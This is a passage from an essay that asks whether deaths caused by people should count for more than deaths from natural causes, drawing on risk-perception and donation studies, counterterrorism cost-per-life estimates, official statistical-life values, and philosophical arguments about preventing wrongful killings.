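Kasperson and colleagues built this idea into a broader account, which they called the social amplification of risk. News of an accident passes through scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends, all of whom can make it seem more or less serious. The amount of coverage, disputes between experts, dramatic details and symbols such as the mushroom cloud also affect how serious it seems. People then act on what they have heard, which has further effects that other people hear about.

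Their main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, but during the crisis people heard that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor within two days. The accident devastated the company that owned the plant, led to stricter regulation and turned many people against nuclear power. It may also have increased the physical danger, because safety checks made nuclear plants around the world shut down and restart more often, and those are the riskiest stages of operation.

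The public can also play down risks. Kasperson and colleagues give the examples of radon in homes, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins, which are cancer-causing substances sometimes found in peanut butter. These include both natural and human-caused hazards, so people don't simply exaggerate human-caused dangers and ignore natural ones.

If an accident is likely to close an industry or destroy trust in regulators, preventing it is worth more than preventing the deaths alone. But that is a reason to count those other losses, not to give each death more weight. These losses also can't fully explain why people react strongly, because strong reactions caused many of the losses at Three Mile Island.

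The account is also hard to test. Kasperson and colleagues presented it as a framework rather than a finished theory, and left open whether it could ever predict which risks the public would amplify. They rejected the idea of a "true" risk that society distorts, so it is hard to say when amplification has gone too far.

### Why victims of war may receive less help than victims of storms

In four British studies, Zagefka, Noor and colleagues (2011, *Donating to disaster victims*) found that the victims of storms received more donations than the victims of war and corruption. This suggests that human wrongdoing doesn't simply make people more generous.

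In one study, 76 relatives of prospective university students read an invented article about an island where a storm had burst the dams and left people facing famine. Some read that the dams were well built but the storm was unusually strong. Others read that the dams were weak because government officials had stolen some of the construction money. On a seven-point scale, willingness to donate averaged 5.31 among those who read about the unusually strong storm and 4.55 among those who read about the theft.

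The flooding and the islanders' hunger are the same in both cases, but donors could have had a practical reason to give less when officials had stolen money for dams, since those officials might steal donations too.

Zagefka and colleagues thought the main reason was that people blame the victims of human-caused disasters. They started from the theory that people want to believe the world is just. Innocent suffering threatens that belief, so people look for ways the victims brought it on themselves. This is difficult after an earthquake but easier after a war, because the victims might have supported one side or elected a bad government. Donors may then think less of the victims in general and assume they aren't trying to help themselves.

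A 2005 survey of 219 students fitted this pattern. Half were asked about the 2004 Asian tsunami and half about the conflict in Darfur, in western Sudan. Students who saw the disaster as human-caused blamed its victims more, thought the victims were doing less to help themselves and were less willing to donate. Because the tsunami and Darfur differ in many other ways, Zagefka and colleagues returned to invented articles for their next experiment.

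Zagefka and colleagues told 115 students about a famine caused by either drought or armed conflict, paid each of them £3 in 50p coins and invited them to put some of the money in an envelope for famine victims. Students gave just over £2 on average. Rather than report the average gift for each cause, they fitted a statistical model in which conflict increased blame, blame reduced how much effort the victims seemed to be making, and lower perceived effort reduced donations. The model fitted well, but that doesn't establish a clear difference between the average gifts. The evidence that people give less real money after human-caused disasters is therefore weaker than the evidence that they say they would.

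The last experiment tested blame directly. All 196 students read about African villages that rebels had destroyed, so the cause was always human. Students gave an average of £1.40 of their £3 when they read that the villagers had supported another militia and taken part in the conflict, and £1.74 when they read that the villagers were impartial. Students also said they would give more to villagers who were working to rebuild, but the villagers' rebuilding had no significant effect on the money students actually gave.

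A human cause may have raised donations in the London experiment with films about bats and lions partly because people don't blame animals for what happens to them. Viewers could be angry with poachers without blaming the lions. When the victims are human, people can blame them too, which may reduce donations even as anger at the perpetrators raises them. If so, the premiums found in studies of seals and dolphins may overstate how much extra people value preventing human-caused deaths when the victims are human.

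Viscusi's suggestion that Americans hold disaster victims partly responsible conflicts with Zagefka and colleagues' finding that people blame victims of natural disasters less than victims of human-caused ones. Both could be right about the victims they had in mind, since someone who builds a beach house in a hurricane zone is easier to blame than a fisherman caught in a tsunami. If both are right, we can't tell how much people will blame the victims just from whether a disaster was natural or human-caused.

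### Helping afterwards and preventing beforehand

The donation studies don't contradict the payment experiments, because aid and prevention use money for different purposes. Paying to stop officials from stealing money meant for dams is a way to oppose the theft. Sending food after the flood does nothing about the theft, and a donor may feel that the officials or their government should pay for the damage. The same donor could give £20 for better inspections and only £5 for food, and still think that a flood caused by theft is much worse than a natural one.

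Aid also goes to a particular group, whose behaviour donors can judge. Before a disaster, nobody knows who the victims will be, so people have less opportunity to blame them.

Donors also care about what their gift will achieve. In *Eliciting donations to disaster victims*, Zagefka, Noor and colleagues asked 219 people to choose between appeals. The victims' need, the likely impact of the gift and the amount others had given all influenced their decisions. *Perceived human and material costs of disasters as drivers of donations* later found that perceived suffering had a stronger influence than material damage. A donor who expects soldiers to seize food supplies may give less to victims of a civil war without thinking that they suffer or deserve less.

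People don't always favor giving less help to victims of human-caused harm than to victims of natural harm. Baron describes an experiment in which people thought that someone who had become infertile should receive more compensation if a drug had caused it than if a natural disease had. They thought so even when the drug company's penalty had no effect on how much the victim received. The company was clearly to blame and the patient had done nothing wrong, so anger at the company and sympathy for the patient may both have led people to favor more compensation.

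### Which explanations hold up

Of the possible explanations, blame covers the most findings. It can account for higher offers to protect animals, which are not at fault, for lower donations to people whom donors hold responsible, and for the lower priority British respondents gave to drivers who had caused their own deaths. It is also consistent with a premium that varies from one human cause to another. A general preference for the natural can't easily explain that variation, and Baron's experiment didn't support it. Such a preference could still explain the result of the lightning study, but so could blame for negligence.

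Dread and betrayal influence some choices, but neither depends in general on whether the cause is human or natural. Signal value is the hardest explanation to separate from blame, because wrongdoing is also evidence of future danger. A company that falsified one safety report has probably falsified others, so even people who care only about the number of future deaths have reason to worry more about that company than about a storm.

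Siegrist and Sütterlin's experiments held constant the number of birds that had died, but did not control how many more participants expected to die later. A further experiment could describe a dam that failed after an inspector lied, and tell half the participants that engineers had since checked every other dam he approved and found them safe. If those participants believed this and still judged the deaths from the dam failure to be worse than deaths from a natural flood, fear of further failures could not be the reason.

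## Do governments spend more to prevent human-caused deaths?

The US government spends far more per life saved on preventing terrorism than on preventing most other deaths, but it does not spend more to prevent human-caused deaths in general. Air pollution is also largely human-caused, and in 2026 federal officials repealed rules that would have reduced it. Most departments also use one value of a statistical life (VSL) for all causes of death. Fear of a huge attack, political pressure and weak analysis may explain the high spending on preventing terrorism better than any decision that deaths from terrorism are worse.

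### What it costs to save a life

Stewart and Mueller's *Assessing the Costs and Benefits of United States Homeland Security Spending* lists what dozens of US regulations cost per life saved, using figures adapted from Viscusi.

| Regulation | Year | Cost per life saved (millions of 1995 dollars) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on unvented space heaters | 1980 | 0.1 |
| Seat belts and air bags | 1984 | 0.1 |
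| Trihalomethanes in drinking water | 1979 | 0.5 |
| Flammable children's sleepwear | 1973 | 1.0 |
| Asbestos limit in workplaces | 1972 | 9.9 |
| Asbestos ban | 1989 | 131.8 |
| Two weedkillers in drinking water | 1991 | 109,608.5 |

People created all of these hazards, yet the most expensive rule in the table costs about a million times as much per life saved as the cheapest. The asbestos ban cost 13 times as much per life saved as the earlier workplace limit on asbestos. Early rules tend to deal with the heaviest exposures, which leaves fewer deaths for later rules to prevent. That is a more plausible explanation for the difference than Americans coming to see an asbestos death as 13 times as bad.

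In 1995, Tammy Tengs and colleagues published a broader comparison of more than 500 life-saving measures in the United States. The median cost per year of life saved was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. Medicine mostly fights natural disease and toxin controls mostly deal with pollution, but the gap between them doesn't establish that governments pay far more to prevent human-caused deaths. Injuries usually come from human activity too, and preventing them cost only about two and a half times as much as medicine. The comparison also included measures that nobody had adopted, so the medians show what saving lives would cost in each field rather than what governments had chosen to pay.

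Spending can be inconsistent even when the cause and the victims are the same. Stewart and Mueller quote a later paper by Tengs and John Graham, who found that the rule on flammable children's clothing cost $1.5 million per year of life saved. About 30% of the children it protected lived in homes without smoke alarms, and alarms would have cost about $200,000 per year of life saved.

### The cost of counterterrorism

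The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart have produced the most detailed estimates for terrorism. In a 2008 report, they calculated that annual federal spending on homeland security was $32.1 billion higher in 2007 than in 2001, after adjusting for inflation. They made three guesses at how many lives the increase had saved.

Terrorists killed an average of 104 people a year in the United States from 1970 to 2001, nearly all of them on September 11 or in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. If the extra spending halved that toll, it saved 52 lives a year at $617 million each. If it prevented all 104 deaths, the cost was $309 million per life. For an upper bound, Stewart and Mueller assumed that it had stopped one attack on the scale of September 11 in six years, saving 500 lives a year, and the cost was still $64 million per life. Federal agencies at the time typically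 considered $1 million to $10 million per life saved reasonable.

Some security measures also cause deaths. Stewart and Mueller cite an estimate that airport delays led people to drive instead of fly, causing up to 516 extra road deaths a year. If that estimate is right, these deaths could offset even the most generous estimate of the lives saved.

They also compared security with smoke alarms, but made a mistake that exaggerates the contrast. They treated $200,000, the cost of saving a year of life, as the cost of saving a whole life, and concluded that alarms could save 890 people a year for $178 million. If each person saved lived another 40 years, the cost would be about $8 million per life and $7 billion in total. That is still an eighth of the lowest figure for counterterrorism.

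Guesses about lives saved are easy to dispute, so Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, turned the calculation around. They worked out how many attacks there would have to be without any security measures for the spending to pay for itself:

attacks needed per year = yearly cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of the loss prevented)

By then they put the increase in domestic counterterrorism spending at $75 billion a year, including intelligence and state and local spending. They assumed that older security measures and a more watchful public would prevent 45% of the losses from terrorism, and that the new spending would prevent another 50%. A bombing like the one in London in 2005 costs up to $5 billion, including lost business and tourism, so the number needed is:

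$75 billion ÷ ($5 billion × 0.5) = 30 attacks a year

The new spending would have to prevent half of those attacks. The same sum for other attacks gives very different numbers.

| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks needed without any security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 1,500 a year |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year |
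| September 11 attacks, 2001 | $200 billion | 3 every 4 years |
| Nuclear bomb at a port | $1 trillion | 1 every 7 years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 1 every 33 years |

In the 12 years after September 11, Islamist terrorists killed 19 people in the United States. Mueller and Stewart concluded that the increase in counterterrorism spending was probably too large, but they did not condemn all of it. The FBI's $3 billion counterterrorism budget would pay for itself if, once every 60 years, it reduced the losses from an attack like September 11 by 90%. Air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much, but Mueller and Stewart thought these measures barely reduced the risk.

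Giving extra weight to terrorism deaths would change these results little. The loss of life on September 11 accounts for only $20 billion of the $200 billion in the table, so doubling the value of each life raises the total by a tenth. Suppose an attack of that size would happen once a decade without security, and the new spending halves the loss. Each attack would then have to cost $1.5 trillion to justify spending $75 billion a year. If the extra came entirely from valuing the victims' lives more highly, each life would have to count for 66 times the usual amount. In Viscusi's survey, terrorism deaths had only about twice the weight of disaster deaths.

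Other calculations count only deaths. Cato Institute (2022), a libertarian think tank's policy handbook, values a life at $15 million and finds that domestic counterterrorism would have to prevent about 4,800 deaths a year to justify its cost. Another Cato Institute analysis finds that the $978.5 billion spent on homeland security from 2002 to 2017 would have had to save 65,233 lives. Terrorists killed 172 people in that period, so security would need to have prevented 99.7% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred. These calculations overstate how many deaths security must prevent to justify its cost, because they leave out every other loss from terrorism.

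### Whether few deaths mean little danger

Supporters of the spending can reply that terrorists have killed few people because security measures prevent attacks. If so, comparing the cost with the deaths that still occur is like calling a vaccine useless because hardly anyone catches the disease.

*Viscusi Speaks*, an undated blog post on Econlib by the economist Bryan Caplan, makes this mistake. Viscusi had told Caplan that he expected an average of 50 deaths from domestic terrorism in the coming year, and Caplan inferred that the United States was spending over $1 billion per life saved. But those 50 people would die despite the security spending. Mueller and Stewart assume that 5% of losses remain after all security measures. If the 50 deaths are that 5%, there would be 1,000 deaths a year without any protection, and the new spending would prevent 500 of them. At $75 billion a year, that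 is $150 million per life saved, which is far less than Caplan's figure but still more than ten times any standard American value of a statistical life.

In a later article, *Terrorism and Bathtubs*, Mueller and Stewart looked for evidence of deaths that security had prevented. They counted 124 Islamist plots against targets in the United States from September 11 to the end of 2017. The plotters carried out 27 of these in some form, and 10 of the 27 were deadly, killing about six people a year on average. Most of the people behind the other 97 plots seemed incompetent, and Mueller and Stewart thought that without arrests the toll might have risen to 12 or perhaps 18 deaths a year.

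Plots that police broke up early are poor evidence of what the plotters might have learned to do, and nobody can count the people who never started planning. Mueller and Stewart answer that security can protect airports and army bases but not every shopping centre, so a determined terrorist can always find another target. They also point out that there were few plots in the months after September 11, before the new measures were in place. Security alone is therefore unlikely to explain the low toll, though it could still have prevented some of the worst attacks.

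A low past toll may also understate the risk of a rare, enormous attack. Law & Liberty's *Do We Spend Too Much on Preventing Terrorism* argues that terrorism deaths, unlike road deaths, vary so much that past figures are a poor guide to the future. Viscusi's forecast also reflects this variation, with an average of 50 deaths but a median of zero. He thought a year without deaths was at least as likely as not, and the average came from the small chance of a bad year.

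If an attack that would kill 100,000 people had a 1 in 50 chance of happening each year, it would cause 2,000 deaths a year on average. There would still be a 74% chance of no attack in any given 15-year period, so we could learn very little about the risk from 15 years without one.

Mueller and Stewart reply that people have often predicted such attacks and been wrong. In 2007, the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year. If he had been right, there would have been a 91% chance of at least one in the next 11 years, but there was none. This is strong evidence against a 20% risk, but not against a much smaller one. For a bomb at Grand Central Station, the spending breaks even at a risk of about 3% a year, and at that risk there would be about a 72% chance of no explosion in 11 years.

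However, the new spending would also have to halve the nuclear risk. Stewart and Mueller note that their figures for homeland security leave out most efforts to stop nuclear terrorism, which involve policing and control of nuclear materials, especially abroad. The possibility of a nuclear attack is therefore a good argument for guarding uranium but only weakly supports spending on airport screening.

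### Floods, storms and pandemics

Natural disasters killed about 630 Americans a year from 1999 to 2008, according to Mueller and Stewart, while terrorists killed about 74 a year from 1970 to 2016. They put domestic counterterrorism spending at about $115 billion a year, or $1.6 billion per death. At that rate, the country would spend nearly $1 trillion a year on natural disasters. That figure is spending per death that occurred, not per life saved, and disaster spending also protects property. But the mismatch is too large for officials to be allocating money in proportion to past deaths.

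Officials also judge spending on terrorism and on natural hazards by different standards, even within the Department of Homeland Security, which handles both. In 2010, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed how the department analyses risk. Mueller and Stewart report that the committee called the department's methods for natural hazards "near state of the art", but found none for terrorism that were good enough for making decisions. Analysts can test their models of floods and storms against long records. Before the department pays a state or city to carry out a flood or earthquake project, it also generally has to show that the project is cost-effective.

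Voters give politicians a reason to neglect natural disasters until they happen. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with government spending on disasters and found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage, so a politician who spends to win votes will spend too little on preparedness.

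This does not mean that voters care less about natural deaths, since a relief cheque is easier to notice than a flood that a drainage project prevented. Politicians can also cut preparedness without immediately harming the public. In April 2025, the Federal Emergency Management Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, cancelled its main grant programme for protecting communities before disasters. A federal judge ruled in December that the cancellation was unlawful.

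Pandemics show the same imbalance between prevention and response. Covid-19, whose origin remains disputed, killed more than a million Americans. Congress provided about $4.6 trillion in response, far more than had been spent preparing for a pandemic. Most of the $4.6 trillion supported households, businesses and public services, so dividing it by the number of lives saved would be a poor measure of how much anyone valued preventing a death.

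Voters reward counterterrorism, so they do not ignore all prevention. This may be partly because airport searches and armed guards are easy to see. Mueller and Stewart also quote two former counterterrorism officials, Jennie Easterly and Joshua Geltzer, who argue that the public explicitly expects protection from deliberate killing and has no such concern about accidents in the bath. If Easterly and Geltzer are right, a real public preference about causes of death does affect budgets. Mueller and Stewart doubt that this preference forces officials to overspend, and in a 2011 article they argue that voters have often accepted a restrained response to terrorism.

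### Official values of a statistical life

American departments mostly ignore the cause of death in their formal calculations. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with figures updated in March 2026, sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses that use 2025 as their base year. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the Department of Health and Human Services' central estimate as $14.1 million. The two figures are almost the same, even though the first department deals mainly with crashes and the second often with disease.

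The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* explains that departments could choose different values for a statistical life, since federal guidance from 2003 cites values from $1 million to $10 million without recommending one. But Robinson and colleagues found in 2010 that the main regulatory agencies adjusted their values for rising incomes, delays before death and costs such as insured medical care, and made few other changes.

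Homeland security came closest to an exception. Under a contract with US Customs and Border Protection, Robinson and colleagues recommended a base value of $6.5 million per death prevented, in 2008 dollars, and suggested double that as a possible upper limit for deaths from terrorism. They stated that their views were not the official position of the Department of Homeland Security.

Later writers made the suggestion sound firmer than it was. The Cato Institute handbook describes $15 million as the "best estimate" of a study for the department, and Mueller and Stewart write that the study suggests valuing lives lost to terrorism at twice the usual amount. The ordinary value used by the Department of Transportation has since risen from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025 because of higher prices and incomes, so an analyst who still used $15 million for terrorism would now add hardly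 any premium.

The value of a life matters less in homeland security than in most fields, because the department often cannot estimate how much a rule reduces the risk of an attack. Its analysts therefore use a break-even calculation, much as Mueller and Stewart do. For a 2008 rule on travel documents at land borders, they estimated the losses that the rule might help prevent at $4.1 billion to $5.2 billion, including $2.7 billion for deaths. Doubling the value of a life would raise the total losses by about 50% to 65%, so the rule would need to prevent a correspondingly smaller share of them to justify its cost.

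One US agency doubled the value it placed on preventing children's deaths. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew the change in February, less than two years after introducing it. Among other reasons, the commission cited weak evidence, the risk of lawsuits and the appearance of inflating benefits to support the rules it wanted, and it said no other agency had used the approach. A department that introduced a premium for human-caused deaths would probably face the same objections.

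Britain has gone further. In its 2001 guidance *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, valued preventing a cancer death at twice its standard figure. The rail industry also once used a higher value for accidents that could kill many passengers, but later returned to a single figure. In the surveys around the Ladbroke Grove crash, people had weighted rail deaths no more heavily than road deaths, so the industry had little reason to keep the higher value. Neither rule depended on whether humans caused the death. Cancers from natural radon and from a factory chemical would qualify equally, and the death of a car passenger killed by a drunk driver would get no extra weight.

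### Deaths without a price

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has moved in the opposite direction on air pollution, one of the largest human-caused dangers. For decades it put a money value on the deaths its clean air rules would prevent, but in January 2026 it stopped doing so for fine particles and ozone, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026).

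The agency argued that its earlier figures had suggested more certainty than it had. It said it would keep estimating emissions and resume assigning money values once it trusted its models enough. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that the agency had published ranges and tests of its assumptions for decades, and that several scientific panels had supported its methods. They also accuse it of a double standard, because its analysis of a new rule for gas turbines still gave the costs to industry in dollars and included only six lines on their uncertainty.

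In 2024, the agency estimated that a stricter limit on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and produce net health benefits of up to $46 billion in 2032. Under the new approach, its analysis would include neither the dollar value of preventing those deaths nor the net benefit. The agency denies that it is undervaluing health, and omitting a value does not officially set it to zero. But decision-makers can easily overlook deaths when only the costs are in dollars.

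*Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published by the research group Resources for the Future in November 2026, estimates that finished and proposed rollbacks of vehicle and power plant rules will cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. That is about 5,000 a year, nearly 70 times the average annual toll from terrorism since 1970. For the power plant rollback alone, the lost health benefits are worth more than twice the savings the EPA expects. These are model forecasts, but they would have to be very far off to reverse the comparison with terrorism.

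### Why a large budget does not prove a high value

A government that valued every life equally would still spend very different amounts on different hazards. Suppose it will pay up to $14 million to prevent a death from any cause. Faulty heaters would kill 100 people a year, and better valves can prevent all these deaths for $1 million per life saved. Terrorists would also kill 100 people a year, and guards can prevent these deaths for $10 million each. The government should pay for both, spending $100 million on valves and $1 billion on guards. It spends ten times as much on terrorism only because each death from terrorism costs ten times as much to prevent.

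Officials may also have expected many more deaths than occurred. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) reports that after September 11, American intelligence estimated that as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives were in the country, and that New York's mayor expected dozens of similar attacks. Someone who believed this could support huge budgets without giving extra weight to human-caused deaths. Similarly, the government tightened airport security soon after TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996, at an estimated cost of $200 million to $300 million per life saved, but investigators later concluded that terrorism was probably not the cause.

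Budgets that grow out of fear are hard to cut. As the Cato Institute notes, officials seem to worry about how the public will react if they relax security measures that are not worth their cost. An official who removes a checkpoint gets little credit for the money saved but may lose her job if an attack follows.

Lobbying and the law also affect spending. Companies can lobby against a pollution limit, and security contractors have reason to support a scanner programme. Hubbell and Krupnick point out that the law often does not allow agencies to base a regulation on its costs and benefits, so an expensive rule may reflect what a statute requires more than what officials think a life is worth. Liability gives private firms another reason to prevent human-caused deaths. A railway company that neglects its brakes can expect lawsuits after a crash, but there is no one to sue for causing a natural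 earthquake.

The way agencies score risk can direct money towards unlikely attacks. According to Mueller and Stewart, the Department of Homeland Security often gave a potential target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, then added up to 20 for the likelihood of one. A major landmark that nobody would attack could score 80, more than the 60 that a modest building might score even if terrorists were certain to attack it. If the department had instead multiplied the likelihood by the loss, the landmark would have scored zero.

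Mueller and Stewart searched the department's documents extensively and found only one published numerical estimate of how much a measure reduced risk. Without such estimates, officials cannot know how much they are paying to prevent a death. We can divide the budget by a guess at the number of lives saved and get $64 million or $617 million per life saved, but no one in government decided to pay either amount.

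## Is there a moral reason to prevent a wrongful death before a natural one?

There may be a moral reason to prevent a wrongful death before a natural one, but it is probably only strong enough to break a tie. The better arguments for giving some human-caused deaths extra weight depend on something besides the wrong itself, such as the fear an attack spreads or the part a society's own rules played in the deaths. Survey answers don't closely follow any of these distinctions, so the extra value people place on preventing human-caused deaths probably doesn't come from careful judgements about wrongdoing.

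### A killer and a rockfall

Anna and Ben are hiking on opposite sides of a valley. A man is about to shoot Anna, who has done nothing to him, and loose rock is about to fall on Ben. A third hiker, Carla, has time to warn only one of them. Either warning would be easy and safe for her to give and would certainly work. Anna and Ben are the same age and have equally loving families. The gunman will die of an illness that evening, so stopping him protects nobody else.

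The case for indifference is that both hikers would lose the rest of their lives. If a death is bad because of what the victim loses, these two deaths are equally bad, and Carla could toss a coin to decide which to prevent.

Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to let someone die, and worse to kill on purpose than as a side effect. Philosophers call these ideas the doctrine of doing and allowing and the doctrine of double effect. Both seem to favour warning Anna. But *War and poverty* (Oberman 2017) argues that the two doctrines mainly tell people when they may harm others, and have no obvious implications for rescuers. The gunman has a duty not to shoot Anna, but Carla would not breach that duty by warning the other hiker instead.

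In *Should We Prevent Deontological Wrongdoing?*, Segev discusses acts that are wrong even though they do more good than harm, such as killing one person to save five. Philosophers disagree about whether such acts are wrong because the agent does harm, intends harm, or uses a person as a means. If Carla warns Ben, she lets Anna die, but she doesn't kill Anna, intend her death, or use her as a means, so none of these accounts gives Carla a reason to warn Anna first. Segev finds this puzzling because most people feel that there is a reason to prevent wrongdoing.

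Someone who thinks that more than outcomes matter can also be indifferent about which hiker Carla saves. According to *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, the duty to rescue is a duty of justice that arises from the direct physical encounter between the rescuer and the person in danger. Carla has encountered both hikers in the same way, so on this account she seems to owe them the same.

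Parfit (1984) described a similar case in *Reasons and Persons*. A dying man, X, intends to murder Y as his last act, while a forest fire threatens Z. You could try either to talk X out of the murder or to rescue Z, and your chance of saving Z is slightly higher. Parfit thought many people would say you should try to save Z. If Y's murder were a worse outcome than Z's accidental death, it would be hard to explain why such a small difference in the odds should decide whom you try to save.

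One objection is that X has already formed his intention, so most of the moral badness exists whether or not he succeeds. Parfit therefore changed the case so that X is a decent man who, like Othello, will murder Y if he comes to believe falsely that Y has betrayed him. You could stop him from forming that belief, and so prevent the evil intention as well as the killing. Parfit expected that many people would still choose the slightly better chance of saving Z, but acknowledged that many others would consider the murder a much worse outcome.

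Oberman's version of the choice puts a number on the disagreement. You can save 100 people from an arson attack or 101 from a fire caused by lightning, and Oberman thinks you should clearly save the 101. Let *w* be the weight of a death from arson, where a death from lightning has a weight of 1. Saving the 101 is right only if:

100 × *w* < 101, so *w* < 1.01

Anyone who agrees with Oberman can accept a premium of less than 1%. He lists Jeff McMahan, Peter Singer, Parfit and Liam Murphy as philosophers who think the type of threat is irrelevant to whom we should rescue. Victor Tadros instead proposes saving the larger number, but putting the victims of intentional harm first when the numbers are equal. In practice, the two positions almost always lead to the same choice.

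By contrast, a rescuer who gave arson deaths almost twice the weight, as the ratio in Viscusi's survey implies, would save the 100 people from arson even if lightning were about to kill 180. Many people who favour a premium might hesitate to do that, though Oberman reports his own judgement rather than poll results.

### Wrongs as part of the outcome

The simplest argument for warning Anna is that her murder would involve two bad things, a death and a serious wrong, while the rockfall would involve only a death.

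In his 1982 article "Rights and Agency", the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed a well-known version of this idea, which he called a goal rights system. In this system, violations of rights make an outcome worse, as does any loss of welfare, so people should take account of violations that others would commit as well as their own. Sen imagined a London shopkeeper, Ali, whom a racist gang plans to beat up. Ali's friend Donna can find out where to warn him only by breaking into another man's room. If rights only limit what Donna herself may do, Ali's right gives her no reason to help, and the other man's right gives her a reason to stay out. Sen thought she should break in, because the beating would violate a much more important right.

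Robert Nozick had considered and rejected a similar idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He called it a "utilitarianism of rights", because it would have us minimise total rights violations just as utilitarians maximise total happiness. Suppose a crime has enraged a mob, which will kill many people unless the authorities punish someone for it. Framing an innocent man would reduce the number of violations, but Nozick thought it would still be wrong. In his view, rights are constraints on how we may act, and we may not break them even to prevent more violations. Hurley (2013), in *Paradox of Deontology*, describes the same intuition, that it seems wrong for one person to violate another's rights even if this would stop two other people from committing similar violations.

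But Carla doesn't have to violate anyone's rights to warn Anna. Nozick's example concerns what we may do to prevent wrongs, and someone can accept his constraints and still think other people's wrongs are worth preventing. Segev points out two possible explanations for why you may not kill one person to prevent two murders. Either you have no special reason to prevent the murders, or you have one and your duty not to kill outweighs it. Nozick's mob example doesn't help us decide between them.

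Wrongs that hurt nobody are a bigger problem for Sen's side. Segev gives the example of someone who breaks a promise with no good or bad effects. If wrongs are bad in themselves, we should accept at least a small harm to prevent this one, yet it seems unreasonable to let anyone suffer even a minor injury to do so. Parfit noticed the same problem with right actions. People could fulfil more duties by making many promises to do things they already intended to do, but this doesn't seem to improve the world. Giving wrongs enormous weight also has consequences that are hard to accept. Parfit cites Cardinal Newman, who thought that one minor sin was worse than all of humanity suffering extreme agony.

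A defender of priority can reply that more serious wrongs make an outcome worse, so an empty promise would add almost no badness and a murder would add a great deal. This accounts for the promises but makes the arson case harder to explain. Few wrongs are more serious than murder, yet 100 murders don't seem worse than 101 accidental deaths.

Segev's discussion of a transplant case points in the opposite direction. A surgeon is about to kill a healthy man and use his organs to save five patients. You could slip the surgeon a drink that would make him fall asleep and forget his plan. Intuitively you should do it, even though the five patients will then die. If we count this as a trade between outcomes, stopping the surgeon prevents one death and one wrong but allows five deaths, so:

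1 death + 1 wrong > 5 deaths, which means 1 wrong > 4 deaths

In Oberman's case, however, the wrong in each murder counts for less than a hundredth as much as a death. A single weight for wrongness can't fit both judgements. One solution, which Segev mentions but considers less common among philosophers, is to say that the good effects of a wrongful act don't count in its favour. The five patients have no claim to organs taken from a murdered man, so their survival gives you no reason to let the surgeon go ahead. You would then have reason to stop him simply because he is about to kill someone. The transplant case would no longer imply that wrongness has a large weight of its own, and would give Carla no reason to favour Anna over Ben.

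An "optimific" wrong is a wrongful act that produces the best available outcome, as the surgeon's would. In *Should We Prevent Optimific Wrongs?*, Mogensen (2016) sets out a plausible argument that we may let other people commit such wrongs. He says that rejecting it would mean accepting that there is always some reason to prevent a wrongful act beyond the harm to its victims, which he thinks would be a mistake. *Preventing optimific wrongings* (2016) replies that bystanders don't generally do wrong by failing to intervene, but that in key cases they may not use the best outcome as their reason for standing aside. Even if this is correct, it limits only a bystander's reasons for doing nothing. It doesn't establish that Anna should be saved before Ben, since Carla isn't trying to use Anna's death to achieve anything.

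Timing raises another problem. Suppose the gunman poisoned Anna's water an hour ago instead, and Carla is carrying the antidote. Carla can still save Anna's life, but it is too late to prevent the poisoning. Segev sees no reason to treat a man lying in front of a runaway trolley differently if someone pushed him there than if he fell. If preventing wrongful acts matters in itself, a rescuer who can't tell whether the push is still happening or has just ended needs to find out, and it isn't obvious that she does. This view would also give extra weight to a police patrol that prevents stabbings, but not to a hospital that saves people who have already been stabbed.

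### What happens to the victim

Other arguments for priority concern what happens to Anna rather than what the gunman does. Ben will be unlucky if the rocks kill him. If the gunman kills Anna, she will lose just as much, but she will also have a kind of complaint that Ben won't, because someone will have treated her life as if it didn't matter.

This version solves some of the earlier problems. Poison that kills its victim arguably wrongs her more than poison that fails, so giving Anna the antidote prevents part of the wrong. It also gives more sensible answers for attacks with many victims. A bomb that kills 100 people is a single wrongful act, so if we count wrongful acts, we should add the same amount for it as for a bomb that kills one. If we instead count the wrongs people suffer, we should add that amount 100 times.

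But Anna's complaint is against the gunman, and it doesn't follow that Carla has a greater duty to help her than to help Ben. Segev argues that appeals to victims' rights mostly restate the feeling that we should prevent wrongs, without explaining it. Even if Anna is allowed to defend herself, she might not have a right to have someone else defend her. Victims are allowed to resist partly because morality shouldn't require people to accept a huge personal sacrifice, and that reason applies to Anna but not to Carla. A defender of priority could answer that a right not to be killed would be worth little if it gave nobody else a reason to protect it. That is plausible, but Ben's need also gives everyone a reason to protect him, so the defender still has to explain why the reason to protect Anna is stronger.

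*Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* raises a more basic objection to distinctions of this kind, arguing that the difference between doing and allowing harm does not matter in the right way to the people at risk. We can apply this thought to the valley by asking what Anna and Ben would have wanted before they set out, when neither knew who would meet the gunman.

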